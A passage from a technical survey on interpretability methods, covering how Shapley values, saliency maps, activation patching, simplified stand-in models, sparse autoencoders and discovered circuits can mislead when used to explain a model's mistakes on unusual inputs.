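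(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

For the door model, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through points like (0.5, 0.5) and never goes near (1, 0), but the scores are still 3.5 and −2.5. A slope describes how the model's output changes when one sensor's reading changes and the other's stays fixed, and the training data contain no example of that.

### The dispute over impossible inputs

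The case against spliced inputs is that they make the model extrapolate, and training does little to ensure that it extrapolates sensibly. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

They measured the effect with data from a known formula. Five of its ten features had equal weight, and they varied the correlation between two of those five. They trained random forests (averages of many decision trees), small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 examples, and repeated this 50 times. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for all three kinds of model. At a correlation of 0.9, for the forests and neural networks, it ranked the two correlated features above the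 other three of equal weight, and often above a feature whose true weight was 20% larger. It still ranked the features correctly for the linear models, because the true relationship was linear and these models extrapolated it correctly to regions without data.

The remedies in this paper, and in a 2021 version with Zhou as a third author, include shuffling a feature only among values that fit the other features, and training a new model without the feature. Retraining can show whether other features contain the same information. It is less useful for explaining one wrong prediction, because the new model may not make the same mistake.

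Hooker and Mentch exempt saliency maps and LIME from the criticism because these methods measure the model's behaviour close to real data. The door example suggests that this is too generous. Even a tiny change to only one sensor moves the input (1, 1) away from the data. LIME also makes larger changes, such as greying out half the patches in a photo, and the result is unlike most photos in a training set.

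Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, make the same objection to Shapley values. The data manifold is the region of possible inputs where real data lie, and a splice of two real examples usually falls outside it. They also show that interventional scores can hide a model's dependence on an attribute. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to rely less on the input for sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, and the two had similar conditional scores, but the interventional score for sex fell to zero. A network can infer sex from the other inputs, so an interventional score of zero for sex does not show that its decisions are independent of sex.

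A more recent test shows how large the distortion can be. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to Boston house values, which average about 22.5 in the dataset's units. For a house worth 8.8, the model predicted 6.0. SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, gave that house's tax feature a score of 448. The researchers plotted the predictions behind this score and found a predicted value of about −1000 for one spliced version of the house. The score of 448 reflects the model's formula, but it is hard to see how it could help explain an error of 2.8. The distortion was much smaller for a neural network and a random forest on the same data, although free shuffling still inflated one of the neural network's importance scores by about 300%.

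Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the interventional approach in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a feature in the world from the number that enters the model. The two sensors agree because they watch the same door, but an experimenter can still enter (1, 0) into the model. To find out how each number affects the output, we have to change it and hold the others fixed, even if such a change never happens in practice. Their main example uses the same kind of data as the door example, with a model that returns *x*₁. The conditional score for *x*₂ on the input (1, 1) is 0.25, although the model ignores *x*₂.

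The door model gets the same conditional scores. This is a serious weakness for someone investigating errors, although Frye and colleagues treat it as an advantage that conditional scores are identical for any two models that agree on the data. If the second sensor fails while the door is open, the model that returns *x*₁ is still right, but the door model returns 6. An investigator can't see this difference from the conditional scores. The interventional score of −2.5 does show that the door model depends on the second sensor in a way the data never tested, even if it is a poor description of how the model handles an ordinary open door.

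Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on what the explanation is for. They illustrate this with two experiments:

- **Loans.** They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant they ranked the features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the average, starting at the top of the ranking. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. A rejected applicant needs to know which numbers this particular model uses.
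- **Genes.** They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes. Here the researchers cared about the biology, and the fitted model was only a means of studying it.

Explaining a model's mistake is more like the loan case. But the loan model was a logistic regression, which adds up its features without interactions, so spliced inputs could do little to distort the scores. The experiment shows that interventional scores are useful when a model behaves predictably on inputs unlike its training data, and many of the models people want explained do not.

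Researchers have not settled the matter, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes it as a controversy. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) propose a compromise in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. They intervene on the features but count only the spliced inputs that land within a chosen region, such as the data manifold. In the door example, that leaves only (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the scores are again 0.25 each. The definition also requires the input being explained to lie inside the region, which rules out many of the inputs on which models fail.

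### When the input is itself unfamiliar

Now suppose the second sensor has failed with the door open, so the input really is (1, 0). The model returns 6, but the right answer is 1.

With the closed door as a baseline, the interventional method gives *x*₁ a score of 6 and *x*₂ a score of 0. These scores are true of the model, because when the second sensor reads 0, switching the first from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 6. The calculation used only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the only unusual input it relied on is the one we want explained. The conditional values are undefined because they require the average output over training examples with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, and there are none. Software that estimates such averages with a second trained model may still produce numbers, but the second model is extrapolating too.

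So the objection to off-manifold queries is much weaker when the input is itself off the manifold. But the scores can still mislead. A technician who read that the first sensor contributed 6 and the second nothing would inspect the sensor that works. If we use the open door, (1, 1), as the baseline instead, the first sensor gets 0 and the second gets 5. Both sets of scores are correct. The scores from the closed-door baseline explain why the output is 6 rather than 0, and those from the open-door baseline explain why it is 6 rather than 1. To explain an error, it makes sense to choose as the baseline a similar input that the model gets right, although an investigator has to know the right answer to find one. Neither set shows that the model learned a rule about failed sensors, just as the squaring network's 24 did not show that it had learned a rule for large numbers.

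The door is also unusually simple. With many features, a splice of an unfamiliar input and an ordinary one can be strange in a new way. For an outlier experiment, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 examples with 20 features each. In 99% of them, all the features were noisy copies of one hidden 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were copies of the opposite value. A detector learned to pick out these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give the five highest scores to the first five features. The interventional explanations failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations failed far less often. The splices had mixed features from examples with opposite hidden values, and these harmless features formed new outliers when combined.

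Conditional scores could work there because the outliers, though rare, were part of the data. For an input unlike anything in the data, investigators have only interventional scores. They should look at the spliced inputs used to compute those scores, as Borgonovo and colleagues did for the house.

### Does the map of a mistake look like a mistake?

With images, people mostly judge attributions by eye. *Uncertainty in AI* (2023) gives a typical example, in which a classifier labelled an unusual picture containing a hat as a beetle. The researchers suggested from the saliency map that the model might have mistaken the edge of the hat for a horn or a hind leg. That may be right, but the map shows only that the output was sensitive to the edge, not what the model took the edge to be.

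In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows that, for a photo of a Siberian husky, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map of evidence for "transverse flute". Such maps tend to highlight edges, whichever class they are for. Rudin objects to publishing maps only for the correct class, because they could look just as sensible for a model that is always wrong. One picture cannot show how common this is, but *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts a 2018 experiment with a model close to that bad. Researchers trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels, so that it could do no better than guess, and many saliency methods still produced a sensible-looking outline of a zero.

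Two years later, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers and checked whether attribution maps revealed them. They tested 15 methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and integrated gradients. They compared maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical pictures score 1 and unrelated noise scores close to 0.

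| Bug | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put every bird in front of sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Maps highlighted the background, with a similarity of 0.78 to 0.98 to the expected map |
| Wrong training labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of the training photos | Maps for mislabelled photos looked much like those from a model trained with the right labels (0.73 to 0.99) |
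| Damaged weights | Reset the network's weights, starting from the layers nearest the output | Maps from several methods that modify the backward calculation of gradients hardly changed |
| Unfamiliar input | Gave pictures of clothes to classifiers of digits, of birds and dogs, and of everyday objects | Many maps looked like those from a classifier trained on clothes |

The result for unfamiliar inputs is the most relevant to off-distribution errors. A digit classifier has no right answer for a shoe, yet its plain gradient maps had a similarity of 0.70 to those from the clothes classifier. Both show something shaped like the item of clothing. Adebayo and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.001) between how the two maps ranked individual pixels, but a person looking at the maps would have had trouble noticing the difference.

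They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers rejected the model that faced unfamiliar breeds, mainly because they could see that its labels were wrong, and the maps added little. Judging a model by its labels works only for people who already know the right answer, and the researchers note that wrong labels may have been unusually easy to spot with dog breeds.

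Saliency maps may not make people expect mistakes. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw maps predicted a classifier's output correctly 60.7% of the time, significantly more often than those who did not. But participants overall expected the classifier to be right in 67.3% of cases, although it was right in only 42.9%.

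### Finding the cause of a mistake from a map

A well-known success of attribution also involves a husky, which a classifier mistook for a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain the error, and it highlighted the snow behind the animal. After seeing such explanations, almost all of their test subjects identified snow as the problem. However, many errors have causes that are harder to see and to suspect than snow.

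Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal a spurious signal that the user doesn't know to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs. In each set, they added a signal unrelated to the task (a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background) to one class. They then compared models that depended on the signal with models that ignored it. They counted a model as dependent if adding the signal to other images switched its prediction to the marked class for more than 85% of them.

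When an image contained the tag, maps from the models that relied on the tag did highlight it. For the hand X-rays, these maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marks only the tag, compared with 0.46 to 0.61 for maps from models that ignored the tag. For the dog photos, the two ranges largely overlapped, at 0.71 to 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.81. An investigator could therefore see the tag highlighted in a misclassified photo and blame it, even though the model had never used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

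In a study of 200 people, participants who saw only the predictions gave the dependent models a median rating of 4 out of 5. SmoothGrad maps lowered this to 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible misleading signals. The median fell to 2 only among participants who had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that tests whether a model depends on a concept the user names in advance.

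Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the maps contain more information than people can see. They used simple computer-drawn images to train 100 networks that depended on a planted signal and 100 that did not, then trained a separate classifier to tell the two groups apart from their heat maps. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on new networks, depending on the signal, compared with 50% for guessing. This is consistent with the digit classifier and the shoe, where maps that looked alike ranked the pixels quite differently. The method is less help with a single mistake, because the classifier must be trained on many models whose faults are already known.

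A more direct approach is to contrast two classes and then edit the image. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) examines why a ResNet-50 classifier labels some dogs as Siberian huskies and others as Alaskan malamutes. Images of the most important concepts for each breed mostly showed noses, eyes and ears, and looked too similar to explain the choice. The researchers then pasted a person into the lower right corner of sixty photos, and the average score for "husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265, level with the score for "malamute". Covering the corner with anything could have caused the drop, so they also tried a black patch, which lowered the husky score only to 0.342.

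## Can the method create the mechanism it reports?

Researchers copy internal activity from one run of a network into another, add a vector to it, or replace part of the network with something simpler, then use the change in output to infer how the model normally works. If the edit leaves the network in a state that no real input produces, this inference can go wrong for much the same reason as with the spliced inputs behind Shapley values. Nobody can judge how odd an edit to internal activity is by looking at it, as anyone could with a photo of a husky that has a person pasted into it.

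### How far edited states stray

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such states divergent representations. They begin with a proof that patching can hardly avoid them. Suppose a layer's activity is just two numbers, and every input of a certain class puts those numbers somewhere in a disc of radius *r*. One input lands at the disc's rightmost point, which is (*r*, 0) measured from the centre, and another lands at the top, (0, *r*). Now take the first number from the first run and the second number from the second run. The patched state is (*r*, *r*), and its distance from the centre is

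√(*r*² + *r*²) = *r*√2

which is about 41% further out than any natural state. Each number is ordinary by itself, and only the combination is new. Many other pairs of inputs would give a patched state inside the disc, but with enough pairs some will fall outside. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box whose sides line up with the coordinates is safe, because in such a box every combination of permitted values is also permitted.

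Grant and colleagues then looked for divergence in language models, using three common methods:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the average difference between two conditions to the model's activity. They tested it in Llama 3 8B Instruct.
- **Sparse autoencoders** re-describe activity as a short list of active features. The researchers compared the original activity in the same model with the version rebuilt from the features.
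- **Boundless DAS** is a variant of distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to find the directions in a model's activity that behave like a variable in a proposed algorithm. Researchers then swap the activity along those directions between runs. The test used a Llama-based model with 7 billion weights.

Grant and colleagues compared natural and edited activity using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far, on average, the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two samples of natural activity. The edited activity diverged even in some cases where the edit changed the output just as intended. The researchers say that divergence alone does not make a method's conclusions wrong.

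### When a strange state matters

Some divergence has no effect later in the network. If the next step multiplies the activity *h* by a matrix *W*, and the edit adds a vector *v* for which *Wv* = 0, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. For example, if later layers use only the sum of two units, raising one by 3 and lowering the other by 3 does not affect them. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless, but only relative to a claim. The edit would not affect a claim about what the layer as a whole passes on, but it could mislead someone studying what each unit contributes.

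Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. In Grant and colleagues' example, a small network has three ReLU units and answers "A" if their sum is positive. Two natural inputs belong to class A and two to class B. The experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to the activity of each B input to try to turn it into an A.

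| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edited inputs get the answer "A", but the first does so through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Someone who looked only at the outputs would count both as successes. An investigator who repairs a wrong answer by patching may likewise produce the right answer in a way the network never does on natural inputs.

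The hidden pathway can also make an edit that works in one context change the model's behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, "C", and a number supplied by the context. The edit seems to work perfectly when that number is 0.5, but when it is 0.9, the first edited input gets the answer "C" even though none of the natural inputs do. They call this a dormant behavioural change, and note that nobody could test every context in which one might appear.

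They propose penalising divergence while searching for the directions to swap. For each patched state, they average natural activity from inputs that already have the intended combination of values, and the penalty grows with the distance from that average. In the Boundless DAS experiment, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. The directions found this way also transferred better to classes left out of the search.

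The penalty cannot guarantee that a hidden pathway stays inactive, since a small step in the wrong direction may be enough to activate one. Grant and colleagues also have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence. The penalty is harder to apply to errors because it needs natural examples with the intended combination of values. If a model failed because a prompt combined things in an unusual way, there may be no such examples.

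### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers often patch a single direction in a component's activity, on the theory that models store information in directions rather than in individual units. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this can create what they call an interpretability illusion. They illustrate it with a network that copies its input *x* to its output by way of three hidden units:

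*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

Normally, only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. If we run the network on *x* = 1 and patch in activity from a run with *x* = 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input were 5, even though the patch didn't change the third unit. The disconnected unit supplied the difference between the two runs, and the patch used that difference to activate the dormant unit.

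Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They swapped activity between sentences that differ only in whether "Mary" or "John" comes first, to try to make the model give the wrong name. They used DAS to find the best direction in the layer 8 MLP, which according to Wang and colleagues contributes little to the task, and separately in the residual stream just after that layer. The residual stream is the running total that every layer adds its output to and later layers read from. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. At 100%, the model would on average have no preference between the two names, and a negative number means that its preference for the right name grew.

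| What the researchers patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activity at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The three patches give consistent results in the residual stream. But in the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and replacing the whole layer's activity does not move the model towards the wrong name. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. They expect such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

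Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answer that these are facts about the network's geometry and that "illusion" is the wrong word. They apply the test, removing the disconnected part, to the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees is the genuine one. Its direction also has a part that the output ignores, and without that part the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the right explanation.

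That figure depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, the output is 5 again. But the same calculation gives 5 for the illusory direction too, so the result doesn't support Makelov and colleagues. The output of this network depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, so every direction that affects the output leaves the same remainder. The example shows how an illusion could arise, but the test cannot detect it in this network.

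Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2 small. The patch in the MLP made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can remove a large percentage of the model's preference without changing its answer. For example, lowering one name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference, but the model still chooses that name. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

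In a second experiment, on facts, Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL, a larger model than GPT-2 small, that made it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They searched for a separate direction for each pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that a search on one pair will overfit to it. This objection seems right for the experiment on facts, but it does not apply to the IOI result, which Makelov and colleagues checked on sentences with new names, objects and wording.

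Both sides accept that the patch changes the output partly through variation that normally doesn't affect it, but they disagree about what to conclude. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel out, with the patch disturbing only one of them. They think this unlikely, since it would have to be true of a great many layers. The −8% is the most useful number for someone investigating a mistake, because it is evidence against the claim that the layer normally passes later heads the information about which name to copy. That evidence doesn't depend on how an illusion is defined. It doesn't rule out the claim that the direction can push the model towards the wrong name, but that claim would not explain why the model gives the wrong name without an intervention.

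### Simplified models that make different mistakes

Researchers can study a simpler stand-in for a model instead of patching the model itself. They usually check that the two give the same outputs on familiar data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether the agreement continues on unfamiliar data. They trained small two-layer transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to complete strings of brackets. After "([", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "]". The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The models were perfect on familiar patterns of brackets and nearly perfect on new ones, but only about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

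The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention, which finds the bracket that needs closing, and compared each simplified model with the original.

One simplified version of the model kept only the few directions along which the attention layer's internal vectors varied most. With four directions, it made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns it often failed where the original succeeded, so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated the original. Grouping similar vectors into clusters had the same effect.

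Another version forced the model to attend only to the bracket with the highest score. It matched the original well except on deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. An investigator who studied only this version would miss some of the original's mistakes, because attention to other brackets helped cause them.

Friedman and colleagues also compared the models' mistakes, using a simplified model with eight directions. When the original gave a wrong answer at depths seen in training, both models tended to attend to brackets two levels too high or too low, so the simplified model gives a plausible account of those errors. Beyond depth 10 the patterns diverged, and the simplified model failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases that the original got right. The simplified model was therefore least reliable at these greater depths, where errors most need explaining.

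Larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code showed a similar gap on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not on more deeply nested Java. The gap was widest for words that had already appeared in the program. When the researchers simplified one attention head that seems to copy such words, the simplified model agreed with the original 75% of the time on Java, and as little as 61% on an unfamiliar language. All these models are small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

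Simplifications of this kind keep whatever varies most in a network's activity, which may leave out something important. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to report two facts about a list of zeros and ones. The easier fact was the value of a single entry, and the harder one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but a plot of its internal activity along the two directions of greatest variation showed two clusters that reflected only the easier fact. A stand-in built from those two directions would have lost the harder fact, and its errors on that fact would come from the simplification rather than the original network.

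### What sparse autoencoders and transcoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are also stand-ins. An autoencoder turns activity *h* into a list of feature strengths *f*ᵢ, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activity by adding up the features' directions *d*ᵢ:

*h* = Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *b* + *e*

Here *b* is a constant and *e* is the reconstruction error, the part the features fail to describe. A transcoder does the same for the output of an MLP, using the MLP's input. Researchers can keep *e* in the calculation, as with the error nodes in an attribution graph, or drop it. Without *e*, everything in the calculation has a description, but the network is in a slightly different state. The rebuilt activity that Grant and colleagues compared with the original in Llama 3 left out *e*, so replacing activity with its reconstruction can itself cause divergence, even if nobody changes a feature.

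An autoencoder's reconstruction error can be small and still contain the part of the activity that decides the model's answer. Suppose the activity is (10, 1), and the model writes "Mary" if the second number is positive and "John" otherwise. An autoencoder that reconstructs the activity as (10, 0) captures 99% of its squared length, but the model writes "John" instead of "Mary" from the reconstruction.

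Average reconstruction scores can hide large errors on the prompts a model gets wrong. If a model gets 1% of prompts wrong, and the reconstruction error on those prompts is ten times as large as on the others, the average rises by only 9%. There is reason to expect larger errors on unusual inputs, since autoencoders and transcoders are trained to keep the error low only on a sample of ordinary text. The request in scrambled letters that Ameisen and colleagues traced is one example. But the inputs a model gets wrong are not always unusual, so reconstruction error needs to be measured separately for unusual inputs and for wrong answers.

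For a single mistake, an investigator can rerun the model without *e*. If it then answers correctly, the features alone don't account for the mistake, even if their labels look sensible.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photos of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photos. They had tested a great many small regions, and some matched by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in a neural network, described in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They replaced all the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers, then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions in its activity still correlated significantly with whether a review was positive.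 A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, also predicted this better than chance.

In earlier studies, saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal methods also produced plausible explanations of random networks. This can happen by chance, but it can also happen because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it. Using a probe, Lampinen and colleagues could read their easy fact from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Such a result correctly shows that the information is present, but not that the network learned to represent it or uses it.

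*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that causal methods can fail in the same way, even though changing the activity and observing the effect is supposed to rule this out. As well as proving the theorem about unrestricted translations, the researchers ran experiments on the IOI task with small language models from the Pythia family. The models they tested had between 31 million and 410 million weights. The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names and then uses it to choose the answer. The researchers trained a translation between the algorithm and each model's activity, then measured how often a patch had the effect that the algorithm predicts.

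With a flexible, non-linear translation, the score was 100% even for models with random weights. The two smallest models still could not do the task after training. The researchers could nevertheless match them to an algorithm that always gets it right, though less closely than before training. Someone trying to explain these models' mistakes would have had good experimental evidence that the models follow the correct procedure.

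Two further results show how to catch this. The score was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the translation's training data, so the translation had learned something about particular names rather than a general procedure. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations, the largest model's scores rose during training roughly as its real ability did. This suggests linear translations are safer, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring them, and even the linear score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy.

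Méloux and colleagues recommend also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network. When they did this for probing, some of the findings disappeared and the rest became much weaker. They call this test a very low bar. It is even lower for explanations of errors, because a method can pass by giving different results for trained and random networks while still giving the same account of a trained network's right and wrong answers.

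### Checking a patched state

Researchers can also measure how far an edited state lies from natural ones. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, builds such a check into software for studying reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. The software collects activity from ordinary runs, computes its average *μ* and its covariance Σ (how much it varies in each direction), and gives each patched state *h* a Mahalanobis distance:

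*D* = √[(*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)]

This measures distance in units of the natural spread. If natural states fill the disc in Grant and colleagues' proof evenly, a point on its edge has a distance of 2, while the patched state at (*r*, *r*) has a distance of 2.8. The software labels a distant state harmless if the patch has little effect on the output and pernicious if the effect is large. The pernicious label is best read as a warning, because a patch that changes the real cause of a mistake should also have a large effect.

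The measure can also miss states that no input produces. If a unit is −1 half the time and 1 the other half, its average is 0, so a patched value of 0 gets the lowest possible distance. Grant and colleagues use additional measures that compare a state with its nearest natural neighbours, which can detect such states. They also suggest checking which ReLUs the edit switches on, which would have exposed the hidden pathway in their three-unit example.

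When studying a failed run, the investigator has to decide which states count as natural. A strange prompt may produce activity far from the average even before patching, so the distance from the average after a patch means little without the distance before it. If the patch is supposed to restore the normal way of getting the right answer, the patched state should also be close to the states of similar runs that succeeded. If it isn't, but the model still gets the right answer, the patch probably works through a different mechanism.

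Comparing methods on the same components can also reveal problems. For two reward models based on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Nadaf ranked components by how much they directly added to the score, and again by how much the score changed when he patched them. The average correlations between the rankings were −0.26 and −0.03, where 1 would mean identical rankings and about 0 would mean unrelated ones. Components that seemed to contribute more were therefore no more likely than others to matter when patched. Nadaf suggests that other pathways may compensate for a patched component, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. If so, a component with a weak patching effect could still have been important in the original run.

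## Do circuits found for a task also explain the model's mistakes at it?

Researchers usually look for circuits using prompts that the model answers correctly, or average over many prompts of which it gets only a few wrong. To test whether such circuits also explain the model's mistakes, Zhang and colleagues compared the circuits' answers with the model's, separately for the prompts the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong.

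### Correct agreement and error agreement

Let *c*(*x*) be the answer that the circuit gives to prompt *x* with everything outside it ablated, and let *y*(*x*) and *ŷ*(*x*) again be the right answer and the model's choice. Correct agreement *A*ₒₖ and error agreement *A*ₑᵣᵣ are

*A*ₒₖ = Pr[ *c*(*x*) = *ŷ*(*x*), given that *ŷ*(*x*) = *y*(*x*) ]

*A*ₑᵣᵣ = Pr[ *c*(*x*) = *ŷ*(*x*), given that *ŷ*(*x*) ≠ *y*(*x*) ]

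A circuit gets credit for an error only if it gives the same wrong answer as the model. A different wrong answer counts as a disagreement, just as the right answer does.

Zhang and colleagues generated 100,000 IOI prompts, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884. They scored several circuits on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the other prompts. Wang and colleagues published the manual circuit, and the others come from automated methods. ACDC removes edges, the connections between components, as long as the output barely changes. EAP-IG estimates each edge's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning trains a switch for every edge. The table shows the results under mean ablation.

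| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness *F* | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Faithfulness here is a rescaled version of the average logit difference *m*:

*F* = (*m*_circuit − *m*_empty) / (*m*_model − *m*_empty)

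An empty circuit, with everything ablated, scores 0, and a circuit with the same average as the model scores 1. The manual circuit scores 0.956, which is close to 1, but it gives the right name on about 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. Edge Pruning's circuits score 1.486, which means that on average they favour the right name more strongly than the model does.

There are only two names to choose from, so guessing at random would match about half of GPT-2 small's errors, and a circuit that always gave the right name would match none. Most of these circuits therefore behave more like one that is always right than like GPT-2 small. An agreement rate calculated over all prompts, right and wrong answers together, would hide this, since the manual circuit's would be 98.8%.

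A circuit's error agreement also depends on the method used to ablate the rest of the network. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ablated activity with activity from a single sentence containing three different names, instead of an average, the manual circuit's error agreement rose to 40.6%, but its correct agreement fell to about 91%.

The three automated methods searched for a circuit whose probabilities for every possible next token stayed close to the model's, including on prompts where the model was wrong. They did not use the right answers, so rewarding those does not explain the low agreement on errors. But the model was wrong on only 135 of the 13,000 prompts in the search. In a follow-up with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues gave the errors half of the total weight. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

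### Tasks on which the gap is smaller

The rarity of errors cannot be the whole explanation, because a gap also appears where errors are common. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) includes multiple-choice science questions from a collection called ARC. In the search data, Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, got 38% of the harder ARC questions wrong. On new questions, a circuit with 1% of the model's edges matched 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

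Results differ on the docstring task, in which a four-layer attention-only network has to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation, choosing from 14 candidates. The network fails on 35% of the test prompts. Under mean ablation, a 500-edge EAP-IG circuit gave the same answer as the network on 69.4% of the prompts it got wrong and 65.6% of those it got right. With 14 candidates, chance can't explain that much agreement, so the usual methods can find a circuit that reproduces errors. The circuit is still mediocre at reproducing correct answers, since it misses about a third of them.

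A small gap can also mean that the circuit matches the model poorly even when the model is right. For the manual docstring circuit, switching from mean ablation to patching in activity from another prompt shrank the gap from 41 percentage points to 8. Agreement on errors rose only slightly, from 35.8% to 38.9%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 77% to 47%.

### Are the errors just near-ties?

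Models often make mistakes when two candidates have almost the same score. If GPT-2 small scores "John" only 0.2 logits above "Mary", a circuit whose logit difference is off by 0.3 may rank "Mary" first. That disagreement alone wouldn't suggest that the circuit has missed a special error mechanism, because any approximation would flip many answers this close.

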